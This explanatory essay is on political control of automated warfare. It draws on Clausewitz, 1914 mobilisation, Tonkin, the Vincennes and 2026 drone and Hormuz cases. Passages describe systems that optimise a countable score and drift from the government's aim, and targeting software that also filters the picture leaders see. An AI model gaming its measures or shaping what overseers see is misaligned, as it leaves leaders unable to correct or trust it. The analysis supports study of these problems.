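# Keeping automated warfare under political control when machines act faster than leaders can decide

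## What does it mean for war to serve a political aim?

Political control of automated warfare means keeping armed forces answerable to a government's purposes when machines do part of the fighting faster than anyone in the government can follow. A government goes to war, or sends a warship somewhere, because it wants something, such as a province, an end to raids across a border, or safe passage for its trade. Its political aim also includes what it wants to avoid, often most importantly a bigger war.

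Armed forces have long handed single decisions to devices. In the Second World War the German navy had a torpedo that homed in on sound, which Hoffman's *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* counts as the first guided and autonomous weapon. The US Navy and Army now field missile defences that can act with some independence. Machines can take over far more decisions than they once could, and they can respond to each other very quickly. This has led to worry about a "flash war", a hypothetical rapid escalation caused by opposing automated systems reacting to each other. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on engineering and partly on the much older question of what keeps any war within the purposes of the government fighting it.

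Most writers on the political aim of war start from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and whose book *On War* was published after his death, in 1832–34. Its first chapter defines war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". Clausewitz pictures two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. The definition separates the purpose of war (imposing one's will) from its means (violence) and its immediate military goal (disarming the enemy). Clausewitz adds that in theory the military goal takes the place of the purpose, and much of the chapter examines what follows from this substitution and why it is rarely complete.

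### Why war in the abstract runs to extremes

Clausewitz begins by imagining war without governments, history or geography, where two forces follow only their own inner laws. He finds three "reciprocal actions" between them, each of which escalates the fighting.

Clausewitz describes three ways in which the two sides in a war push each other toward extremes. First, a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so the restrained side has to match it, and the only limit left is the force each can use against the other. Second, until a side has beaten its enemy, the enemy may beat it and dictate terms, so each must try to disarm the other completely, however little either wanted to at the start. Third, each side must match its effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treats as the product of the enemy's available means and strength of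 will. Means can be roughly counted, but will can only be guessed at from motives. When one side raises its effort above its estimate of the other's resistance, the other does the same, and the first has to raise its effort again.

Neither side has to be bloodthirsty or stupid for this to happen, because each step is a sensible response to the one before. The province or trade route that started the quarrel plays no part in the reasoning. Clausewitz usually calls the result absolute war. Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* prefers "pure war", arguing that he was following Kant's habit of isolating the pure essence of a thing. It also notes that he sometimes lapsed and wrote as though Napoleon had achieved pure war.

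### Why real wars stop short

Clausewitz argues that war would reach its extreme in reality only under three conditions, and he denies that any of them holds: the war is an isolated act that arises suddenly and has no connection with the states' earlier history; it consists of a single decision or several simultaneous ones; and its result is complete in itself, so that no thought of the political situation afterwards can influence the war.

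War is not an isolated act, because the opponents already know something about each other. Each side can judge what the other will do tomorrow from its character and its actions today, so neither has to assume the worst that logic allows. War also "does not spread to the full in a moment". Human imperfection on both sides moderates what each does.

War consists of successive acts, and each side can judge its next effort by the result of the last. If a single blow settled everything, each side would prepare to the utmost, since it could never make good an omission. Nor can a state use everything it has at once. It can move its whole army on the first day, but not its fortresses, rivers and population, and allies often join only after the war has begun, sometimes to restore a balance that the first battle upset. Because people know that a later decision is possible, they shrink from excessive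 effort at the outset. Clausewitz adds that whatever one side omits out of weakness gives the other a real reason to limit its own efforts, so reciprocity can reduce the fighting as well as escalate it.

The result of a war is never final. A defeated state often sees its defeat as a temporary evil that politics may later repair, which lowers the stakes for everyone.

Once the pull towards the extreme weakens, the political aim again determines how much effort a government makes. The less it demands, the less resistance it should expect and the less force it needs. It will also give up the aim more readily if it values it less. Clausewitz uses this to explain why wars vary in intensity, from extermination down to an army that only observes.

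Clausewitz also asks why two sides ever pause once they are fighting. If waiting four weeks would help one commander, it would seem to hurt the other, who should therefore strike now. Unbroken action, he says, would drive war back towards the extreme. It would inflame feeling and tie cause more closely to effect, so that each act mattered more and carried more danger. Yet in many wars the fighting took up by far the smallest part of the time. He offers two explanations. The first is that defence is stronger than attack, so a commander whose prospects are getting worse may still be too weak to attack, and may do better to wait and fight a defensive battle later. The second is that a commander knows his own position but has only uncertain reports of his opponent's, and because people tend to overrate an enemy, they hold back. He concedes that ignorance can just as well lead a commander to attack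 too early. Pauses spread the action over more time, and the slower a war goes, the more easily a commander can repair a mistake.

Much of this comes from what Clausewitz calls friction, the accumulated difficulty that separates real war from war on paper. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, divides friction into danger and exertion, which wear people out, and uncertainty and chance, which spoil their plans. Friction causes accidents and also slows things down.

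### Grammar and logic

Clausewitz calls war a continuation of policy by other means. He argues that the violence of real war rises and falls, and that war lasts long enough for "a guiding intelligence" to change its course. He rejects as "radically false" the idea that war is unrestrained force, which would escape the control of policy as soon as it began and follow only its own laws, as a mine can explode only in the direction set by earlier preparations. In his account, the political aim must be adapted to what armies can do, and fighting may change it, but it remains the first consideration.

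Clausewitz returned to the point in Book 8, chapter 6B, where he argued that dealings between governments continue during war, with other means added. In a passage reproduced in the blog essay *Clausewitz, On War, Book VIII*, he writes that people tend to assume war suspends these dealings and puts a wholly different condition in their place. War may have its own grammar, he held, but not its own logic. Grammar here means the way forces fight, such as how artillery supports infantry or why an army must guard its supply line. Logic means the reason for fighting at all, which comes from politics. Saunders (2020), in *Logic and Grammar*, cautions that the German word *Politik* covers both "policy", a course that a government has chosen, and "politics", the whole struggle that produces such choices. An English reader who sees only "policy" may imagine something calmer than Clausewitz had in mind.

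He suggested seating the commander-in-chief in the cabinet so that ministers would understand what they were asking for. Not every soldier accepted the principle. Saunders cites the view of Helmuth von Moltke, a later chief of the Prussian general staff, that policy must never interfere in the conduct of the war itself.

The first chapter of *On War* ends by describing war as a "wonderful trinity" of passion, chance and reason, in proportions that vary from war to war. Clausewitz links passion chiefly to the people, and chance to the general and the army. Reason is part of war because war is the instrument of a government.

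### The working vocabulary

Clausewitz had no terms for machines that fight, and an imaginary case makes the modern ones easier to understand. A government sends a frigate to escort its tankers through a strait beside a hostile neighbour. It wants the tankers to get through without a war.

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. If the frigate sinks a patrol boat that was only shadowing it, the neighbour will regard the sinking as escalation, even if the captain considers it routine defence.

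Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. A frigate's rules might allow it to shoot down any incoming missile but forbid it to fire at the launcher on shore.

A delegated system is a machine, or a chain of people and machines, authorised in advance to take military actions without a new political decision. The frigate's missile defence becomes a delegated system when the captain, acting under those rules, switches it to automatic.

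With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. On a ship, for example, an officer would press a key before each interceptor launches. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the interceptors would launch without the officer's approval, but the officer could switch them off.

Machine speed is a pace of action and reaction too fast for a person to assess each step before the next. A frigate's jammer and a shore radar might each change frequency many times in response to the other while an officer reads a single alert.

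Political coupling is how far the actions of armed forces follow from political leaders' decisions, and how far leaders can still change those actions. For example, it is stronger when ministers can make a frigate turn back before it fires again than when their order arrives after the shooting is over.

Political coupling requires that military action follow from a political decision and that leaders can still change it once it has begun. The first condition can be met without the second. Clausewitz's mine explodes exactly as its makers arranged, but nobody can alter the explosion once it has begun. A delegated system may likewise carry out a decision exactly as leaders intended, yet leave them unable to change what it does after it starts.

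### What machine speed does to Clausewitz's brakes

Clausewitz wrote about armies that moved on foot and by horse. Any conclusion about automated weapons drawn from his text is an inference, and he might have disputed it.

This suggests that several of Clausewitz's restraints work only because war takes time. Each side needs time to judge its opponent by his conduct, and to see the result of one act and use it to gauge the next. Allies need time to declare themselves, and commanders need time to discover and repair mistakes. Suppose two delegated systems exchange a hundred actions in ten seconds. The machines act in succession, but the two cabinets learn of all the actions together, so for them the exchange is close to the "several simultaneous" decisions that Clausewitz named among the conditions for the extreme. Pauses in the fighting also disappear, because software doesn't need to rest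 or wait for better weather.

Speed does less to weaken his other brakes. The result of a ten-second clash is no more final than that of any other battle, and the loser can still decide to treat it as a passing evil. A clash that short also can't draw on a whole country, only on weapons already within reach and already authorised. This limits the damage, though the limit is low for two frigates and very high for two missile forces.

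Some of the brakes on war depend more on people than on time. Clausewitz's commanders shrink from excessive effort, and they wait because they overestimate the enemy. A machine does neither unless its designers build in something equivalent. If a radar contact is uncertain, the machine will fire or hold fire according to a setting someone chose beforehand, so the uncertainty that used to delay action could just as easily trigger it. Slowing the machine down would not by itself restore the restraint that a hesitant general provided.

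De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from current events. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* imagines two great powers with equally good military AI. A detection triggers a response, which triggers a counter-response, and each system treats the other's adjustment as a new threat. Kennedy and Khrushchev had days in 1962 to write to each other, hesitate and back down, but their successors might have minutes or seconds. Speed would itself become a cause of escalation, because the side that stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. This is a projection, as she acknowledges, because recent wars have not set two equals in AI against each other. Russia has lagged behind a Ukraine with Western support, and Iran could not respond in kind to the AI-assisted American and Israeli campaign of early 2026.

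### When politics is the accelerator

Clausewitz gives little support to the idea that leaders are the calm party and that the danger lies in losing touch with them. He warns that between two peoples in a sufficiently hostile mood "a very trifling political motive" can produce an explosion. In the closing paragraphs of chapter 6B, which Bibliomania carries in an older translation, he asks why the wars after 1789 came so much nearer to the absolute form. He attributes this to a change in policy itself, which the Revolution brought about in France and then across Europe, rather than to French generals escaping their government's control. The new policy called up energies that had been unimaginable under the old one. As Saunders reports, the French writer Raymond Aron drew the general lesson that policy can either moderate a war or drive it towards totality.

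Napoleon's 1812 campaign suggests that close political control can drive a war on instead of restraining it. He was both head of state and commander, so political and military decisions were as closely joined as they could be. Yet according to an analysis that Saunders quotes, he had to keep advancing to hold his support in Paris, and the Tsar could deny him success simply by refusing to make peace.

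The First World War poses a different problem for the inference. Saunders cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's finding that no civilians controlled Germany's war plans before 1914, which left the army free to choose an over-ambitious offensive that served its own organisational interests. Coupling failed there over years of peacetime planning, without any machine setting the pace. The war then lasted more than four years, which gave governments ample time to reconsider, but they mostly chose to go on. Machines are not the only suspected cause today either. According to the summary of his article in Politique étrangère's *Sommaire* (2026), Benoît Durieux sees a general weakening of the political, social and strategic mechanisms that used to contain escalation.

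Leaders may also want speed. In Book 8, chapter 9, on wars that aim at the enemy's complete overthrow, Clausewitz argues for speed in terms that an advocate of automation could use. He says that wasting time wastes strength, that each pause gives the enemy fresh chances, and that there should be no talk of rest after a great victory. A government with that aim, or one that expects an attack too fast for any cabinet meeting, may delegate decisions deliberately and for good reasons. Hoffman thinks that cyber and hypersonic missile attacks make advance delegation plainly necessary. Still, the speed Clausewitz had in mind was that of a marching army. Napoleon crossed into Russia in June 1812 and reached Moscow in September, and he could have changed his mind on any day in between.

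So the inference holds in a narrower form. Time gives leaders the chance to act on whatever aim they have, including a wish to stop, but it does not make them moderate. At machine speed they may lose that chance, whether they are cautious or reckless. The loss is worst when the aim is limited, as with the frigate, because the government then has the most to lose from fighting that goes further than it intended.

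### Does AI change war's nature, or only its character?

Strategists have mostly argued about this by distinguishing war's nature from its character. Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University, says war's nature consists of violence, the clash of opposing wills and political direction, while its character is how people fight at a given time. Gunpowder changed war's character but not its nature. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2017 that he was starting to believe AI would change war's nature as well.

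Hoffman writes that autonomy could weaken political direction by forcing governments to delegate their responses to lower levels, and he counts this among the ways in which the nature of war will change. He also holds that war remains an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and maintain the machines. The two claims are consistent only if the nature of war can change by degrees, an idea he borrows from the Clausewitz scholar Antulio Echevarria. His *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* goes a little further. It describes war's nature as largely enduring but "not immutable" and suggests that machine calculation may one day deserve recognition as a fourth element of Clausewitz's trinity.

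*Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Alloui-Cros, 2022) argues that AI leaves war's nature unchanged as long as humans remain in control and can choose whether to apply what the machine proposes. Alloui-Cros argues that automation is old, since a landmine already works without human intervention, and that faster combat continues a trend that runs from swords through muskets to ballistic missiles. He expects that enemies will learn to exploit machines with fixed rules, because they are predictable, and that machines with flexible rules will make more mistakes, so neither kind will take over all the fighting. He also holds that war begins and ends in human passions, which nobody can delegate. He was thinking of systems that excel at a single task, which is a poor description of the general-purpose models of 2026. The larger weakness is that his argument depends on human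 control. He mentions the fear that response times may shrink until only pre-programmed systems can react, and if that happens, humans will not be in control in the cases that matter most.

Compagnoni, replying in the same magazine, accepted the conclusion for narrow AI but disputed it for machines with general intelligence. Much of his essay speculates about conscious machines, including a war "by algebra" in which two perfectly rational commanders calculate the outcome and skip the battle. (Clausewitz had mocked a similar idea among theorists of his own day.) His most useful point applies even if the machines are not conscious. If each side knows that the other's super-intelligent system will attack relentlessly, each must prepare to defend itself just as relentlessly, and the result may be mindless acceleration. Programmers can prepare such a system better than a mine by writing policy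 limits into it beforehand, but as with a mine, policy has a smaller role once the fighting has started.

Historians of war tend to emphasize continuity over change, though less firmly than they once did. Strachan (2026) observes in *War and Technology* that new technology has repeatedly altered how battles go without overturning the principles of war, and that Clausewitz looked to society and politics for the main causes of change. But Strachan counts the prospect of general AI among three developments that may now amount to a real revolution.

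De Roucy-Rochegonde fairly presents the arguments for continuity, which are that the front in Ukraine resembles the Somme, that commanders also sought faster decisions with the field telegraph and radar, and that AI takes no part in the political choice to use force. She disagrees with the conclusion because she thinks AI changes the people who wage war. Some of her evidence is thin, such as studies of how satellite navigation affects memory, which she extends to soldiers. Her narrower argument is stronger. Operators have less and less time and more and more data, and they cannot see why a system picked a particular target, so they tend to approve what it proposes. In practice, the human in the loop then has only a veto. This formally meets Alloui-Cros's condition, since a person can still refuse, but that person may not have had time to find a reason to.

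## How do political aims reach a machine, and where can they be lost?

A government's aim passes through several people before a weapon acts on it. Ministers decide what they want. A headquarters turns their decision into a military objective, staff officers and lawyers write rules of engagement to go with it, a commander explains what the operation is for, and somebody enters settings into a machine. Each of these people restates the aim in terms the next one can use, and each restatement leaves something out. People further down can often make up for the loss, as when a lieutenant who receives a foolish order guesses what its author wanted, but a machine with fixed settings can't do this.

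The example of the frigate escorting tankers past a hostile neighbour now has a real counterpart in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran have fought on and off since 28 February 2026, and by late in the year the fighting centred on the strait. A fifth of all traded crude oil and natural gas passes through it, according to Fortune's *Trump orders shoot and kill on small boats in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

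### From a decision to a setting

The cabinet in the example wants to keep tankers moving and avoid war, and these aims can conflict. Few cabinets ever decide how many tankers they would accept losing before they fought, and individual ministers may have quite different numbers in mind. Ministers also know things that never reach the navy, such as that secret talks are due next Thursday.

A headquarters can't plan from a wish, so it gives the navy a specific task, which is to bring twelve tankers a week through the strait and keep the channel free of mines. This task reflects the government's wish for safe passage fairly well, but reduces its wish to avoid war to a limit on how the navy carries out the task. It leaves out the trade-off between the two wishes and the date or event after which the government would no longer want the escorts.

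Rules of engagement then sort actions into permitted and forbidden. In this case they also let the frigate sink boats that lay mines. Sorting actions this way loses differences of degree. Both governments might tolerate the sinking of one boat, but sinking nine in an afternoon might mean war. The rule permits sinking all nine because each one was laying mines.

The wording of an order can also change as it passes down the chain of command. On 23 April 2026, while holding to an indefinite ceasefire, President Trump posted that he had ordered the navy to "shoot and kill" boats laying mines in Hormuz. An official quoted in Air University's *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally* said the commanders' rules also covered Iran "otherwise threatening American commercial shipping or American forces". If a fast boat with nothing on its deck runs close to a tanker, the commanders'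 rules arguably cover it, but the president's post does not. The president may have meant the wider version, but a captain has to act on one or the other, and during a ceasefire that choice could decide whether the fighting resumes.

Armies have a remedy for such losses called commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose that lets subordinates depart from the plan when it no longer fits. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the practice largely to the Prussian and German armies. The elder Moltke preferred general directives to detailed orders because battlefields had grown so large, and later German doctrine pushed decisions down to junior leaders. American joint doctrine now prescribes a version of this called mission command. A statement of intent restores some of what the rules leave out. For example, a captain who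 knows that his government wants no war may let a boat go even though he could lawfully sink it.

The last step is to translate political aims into machine settings. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the retired US general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan argue that commanders will have to program systems before a battle instead of controlling them during it. To do so, commanders must express their intent as geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions, and decide what a system should do if communications fail or something unforeseen happens.

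Suppose the frigate launches armed drones to patrol ahead of the tankers for six hours, in a box 20 kilometres long and 8 wide. They might be set to target any boat under 15 metres that approaches a tanker at more than 30 knots, and to abort if they lose radio contact for ten minutes. A sensor or a clock can check each of these conditions, but none includes the reason it was set. The drones could therefore treat a smuggler racing home past a tanker as a target and ignore a slow dhow carrying mines under a tarpaulin.

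The settings may also miss what matters most politically. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 US forces destroyed an uncrewed Iranian vessel that was trying to lay mines in the strait. A government worried about escalation cares a great deal whether a sinking kills anyone, but length and speed alone would not distinguish that vessel from a boat with six people aboard.

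Settings still have the advantage that a minister's staff can read them, test them on past incidents and object to them, whereas nobody can inspect a captain's private understanding of the intent. Petraeus and Flanagan's list could force a government to state which actions it forbids, which it can avoid doing when its orders are vague.

A commander could try stating the intent directly to a machine. The general-purpose models of 2026 can read a paragraph about tankers and war and discuss it sensibly, but it is less clear whether they would apply it reliably. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports tests in which the American company Vals AI found that leading models flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems were given an artificial image, once with a prompt describing a realistic scene with wounded people and medics, and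 once with a prompt presenting it as a computer game. These were not fielded military systems, but protecting medics is among the oldest and clearest rules of war, and an instruction to "avoid a wider war" is much harder to apply to a picture.

### What machines may already decide

Air and missile defence is the oldest large case of delegation. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own once the crew switches it to automatic. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews of Aegis, the navy's larger air-defence system, enter "doctrine" statements in advance that specify what counts as a threat and whether the ship may fire at it automatically. The delegation is narrow, because the targets are mostly missiles and aircraft near the ship and crew members stay at the controls.

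The machine has usually done less in drone attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, notes that Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target that an operator has already chosen. The machine seems to have done more in two incidents, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

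The earlier one rests on a manufacturer's statement. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* in 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years before with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the killings as established and quotes him as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies the account with "if true", calls the mission a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's own rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, since he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones.

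Investigators' findings support the later case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza reports that Ukrainian specialists examined its wreckage and that of similar drones and found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could also examine the terrain images it stored for navigation and code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sent it to the petrol station and that it chose its final target there, probably propane tanks.

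This evidence is much stronger than a maker's account, but it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia, and the published photographs show other drones from the same attacks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) drew on the same *New York Times* report, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

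Even specialists are unclear about how far Russia has got overall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later, it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" has a weaker meaning in the second.

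Its main argument concerns the software that directs weapons, rather than the software on board them. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, analyses video with AI, and helps units keep track of hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In the United States, the Maven Smart System supports intelligence and targeting work, and the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. Such software already combines data and assigns targets, and CSIS expects it soon to select and engage them without an operator. If so, this software will make the decision to kill, and a government that checks only the settings of each drone will not be overseeing that decision.

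Speed is only one reason to delegate decisions to machines. According to CSIS, a single small attack drone takes three to six people to operate, and most uncrewed systems become useless when the enemy jams their radio link. An army that is short of soldiers and constantly jammed has good reason to want drones that can complete a mission without an operator, even when the enemy acts slowly.

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The command doesn't fully exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and 7 January for sending the president a nominee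 to lead the command. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate available authorities if legislation does not arrive. The command's approved mission, to build, sustain and keep adapting cheap uncrewed forces, doesn't settle which decisions the machines may take.

### Orders that outlive the aim

A system can work as designed and still fail its government, most simply when the government's aim changes but the system's orders don't. Mines are the extreme case. De Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), counts even anti-personnel mines as autonomous weapons. A sea mine usually has a set area and target type but no useful time limit. If Tehran agreed tomorrow to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the mines it had already laid could still sink tankers.

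American policy in the strait has also shifted within weeks. Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026) reports that Trump announced a plan to escort commercial ships and then abandoned it, and that a month later the military was trying less public ways to protect them. Crewed ships can receive such a change by radio, but a drone with a jammed link would keep following the old plan until its fuel or timer ran out.

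July 1914 is the best-known case of governments caught by orders they had prepared for another situation. Each continental power had planned in peacetime how to call up its reservists and carry them to the frontier by rail. The German plan used about 11,000 trains, and changing part of it could disorder the rest. The German general staff expected to fight France and Russia together and meant to beat France before Russia was ready, so German troops had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilisation. Germany therefore could not mobilise and keep its army waiting behind the border, as Russia could.

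The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made this the centre of his explanation in *War by Time-Table* (1969), having described the war in an earlier book as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In his reading, the governments used mobilisation as they had used threats in earlier crises, to deter an opponent or make it back down. Russia wanted to stop Austria-Hungary from crushing Serbia. It considered mobilising against Austria alone, but its generals objected that a partial mobilisation would wreck a general one if Germany joined in. So Russia mobilised fully. Germany mobilised in response, which meant invading Belgium and attacking France, whatever the Balkan quarrel was about.

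The events of 1 August fit his account best. Soon after Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the German mobilisation order, his ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. By his own later account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce a disorderly crowd with no supplies. The Kaiser still ordered the troops on the western border to halt, but a small detachment had already entered Luxembourg to seize a railway station, and it stayed until a second party arrived and told it to leave. Late that evening the British made clear that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead in the west.

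For a few hours, the head of state had a new aim and no orders to match it. Railways were only part of the reason. The general staff had kept an alternative plan for deploying against Russia but stopped updating it in 1913. Hermann von Staabs, who had run its railway section, later published a book arguing that the trains could have taken most of the army east. Officers had given up that flexibility in peacetime, amid the lack of civilian control that Snyder described.

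Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, objects to the larger claim in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990–91). He accepts that German mobilisation meant war, but argues that the politicians knew it. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned St Petersburg that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented. The next day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed the Tsar for general mobilisation because he had concluded that war was coming anyway. In Berlin, Bethmann held off the generals' demands until news of the Russian decision arrived. In Trachtenberg's view, these men knowingly took a terrible risk, and were not carried past a point of no return without noticing it. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer in thinking that German leaders wanted the war give the timetables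 even less weight.

Trachtenberg's explanation of why the war began seems stronger than Taylor's. But Taylor is still right that the plans left leaders few choices in the final days, and 1 August showed how few. Trachtenberg's account of 1914 is less reassuring when applied to machines, for two reasons. First, a tsar could grasp that mobilisation meant war, whereas few ministers will know the combined effect of the settings in hundreds of delegated systems. Second, leaders in 1914 still had time to change their minds. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July but withdrew the order that evening, after a telegram from the Kaiser, while an officer was waiting at the telegraph office to send it out.

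### A measure that stands in for the aim

Governments want safe passage for ships, but their forces report what they can count. On 25 October 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, flew over Hormuz and declared it "free and clear of Iranian sea mines". *Hormuz turns into war zone* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account that Iranian missiles and drones hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November as they tried to leave under American protection. US forces were shooting down about a dozen Iranian drones a day over the same period. The Pentagon said most of the information was inaccurate. If the figures are even roughly right, the counts of mines and interceptions both looked good while commercial ships were still being hit.

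An admiral can notice when a measure no longer reflects the political aim and ask for a different one. A machine that selects actions by their expected effect on a score will keep raising the score, and the better it is at that, the further its actions may depart from the aim the score was meant to represent. If a frigate's drones were judged by the number of hostile boats they sink, they would score highest on the day a neighbouring country sent out its whole fleet, even if the government had wanted to prevent that.

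The new American command's mission statement includes a measure, "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than what one spends. Cost is a reasonable concern. Stephen N R reports that the United States has lost 69 drones since the war began, each costing over $20 million, while an Iranian Shahed attack drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000. But a navy could win the cost exchange and still fail to get any tankers through.

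The other half of the aim, "no wider war", is even harder to measure because success means that something doesn't happen. A commander can learn little about how close a wider war is by counting the days without one. Staff officers can score tankers delivered and mines removed, but they will have trouble scoring restraint. A system tuned on what people can count will therefore tend to favour action, even if nobody intended that.

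The Zaporizhzhia attack shows the same substitution on a small scale. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Whatever the operators wanted to achieve at the petrol station, the drone could only look for objects that resembled its training images. It is impossible to know whether the operators would have called off the attack if they had been able to see who was there.

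### What reaches the cabinet

Leaders can correct a bad measure only if they learn that it is bad, and they depend on others to tell them. The problem is older than software. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never took place. President Johnson ordered air strikes the same day. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later found that the agency had left most of the relevant intercepts out of its reports, and that the omitted intercepts indicated there had been no attack. The navy faithfully carried out Johnson's political decision, but he had made it without knowing that this evidence had been left out.

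Systems like Delta and Maven now make such selections all the time, because no minister or general could look at every sensor feed. The danger is that the same software may both pick the targets and produce the picture leaders use to judge how the fighting is going. If it misclassifies fishing boats as hostile craft, the display will show the frigate's drones destroying hostile craft, and a minister who asks for more detail will get information based on the same error.

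Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones fly behind enemy lines under jamming, nobody can verify what they saw or attacked, even afterwards. In October 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that many of these systems are opaque and raise the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, while forces can engage more targets each day than ever before (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). He cited no case in which leaders had escalated because of a machine's false picture. Tonkin is a reason to take his warning seriously, because trained people who knew how much was at stake did all the filtering there.

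### Automatic acts that look like messages

When the frigate's drones sink a boat, the neighbour's government will try to interpret the sinking without being able to see the drones' settings. It will see that a foreign warship has killed its sailors, and it will probably assume that somebody decided to do so to send it a message.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how strong that assumption can be. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. A person gave the order to fire, so the mistake was human rather than automatic, but it raised the same question of how to interpret the act. Washington called it an accident, while Tehran said it was deliberate. Some historians think Iranian leaders took it as a sign that America was entering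 the war against them, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later. If so, a false signal helped shorten the war, but nobody could have counted on that result.

Governments don't always assume that a harmful act was deliberate. In August 2026 a decoy drone carrying explosives blew up in Bulgaria, a member of NATO. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026) records that the Bulgarian defence minister saw no reason to think it intentional, and that Ukraine denied having deliberately targeted the country. Bulgaria had no quarrel with Ukraine and little to gain from starting one. Iran, by contrast, had just been shooting at the ship that killed its citizens in 1988. The two cases suggest that a government's interpretation depends on the existing relationship at least as much as on the act. This is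 a problem for automatic weapons because states deploy them mainly against enemies, who may be more likely to treat an accident as deliberate.

Telling the enemy beforehand which weapons are automatic might help, but it would also show them how to set those weapons off. And it would let any government blame a machine for an attack it had ordered, which would be difficult to disprove.

### Fire that the enemy invites

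An enemy may want the system to fire. In June 1982, over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, Israel sent up drones and decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian radar. The Syrian crews switched on their guidance radars and launched missiles, as their job required. Israeli forces used the radar signals to find the batteries and destroyed most of them. Alloui-Cros predicts that enemies will exploit fixed rules because they are predictable. This applies more strongly to software that reacts the same way every time than to human crews, who can learn from a trick once they have seen it.

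The motive can be political as well. The frigate's neighbour may want to look like the victim, or to split the frigate's government from its allies. If it works out that the drones attack any small boat closing at more than 30 knots, it can send one at that speed and film the attack from the shore. Uncrewed boats make this easier, since the neighbour needn't sacrifice anyone. It could also use them to run down the frigate's ammunition. In Hormuz, Stephen N R reports, American officials worried that supplies of some critical munitions were running low as cheap Iranian drones arrived daily. Those drones were real attacks that hit ships, but they also wore down the defence.

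No single setting removes the problem. A higher speed limit makes the drones harder to provoke but lets a real attacker come closer before they react. Keeping the criteria secret helps only until the enemy has watched a few engagements. A human officer who suspects that an approaching boat is trying to draw fire can hold back, but giving him time to form that suspicion puts the tankers at more risk. Petraeus and Flanagan worry about the further danger that the other side's automatic defences will reply in kind, but provocation works even when only one side's system is automatic.

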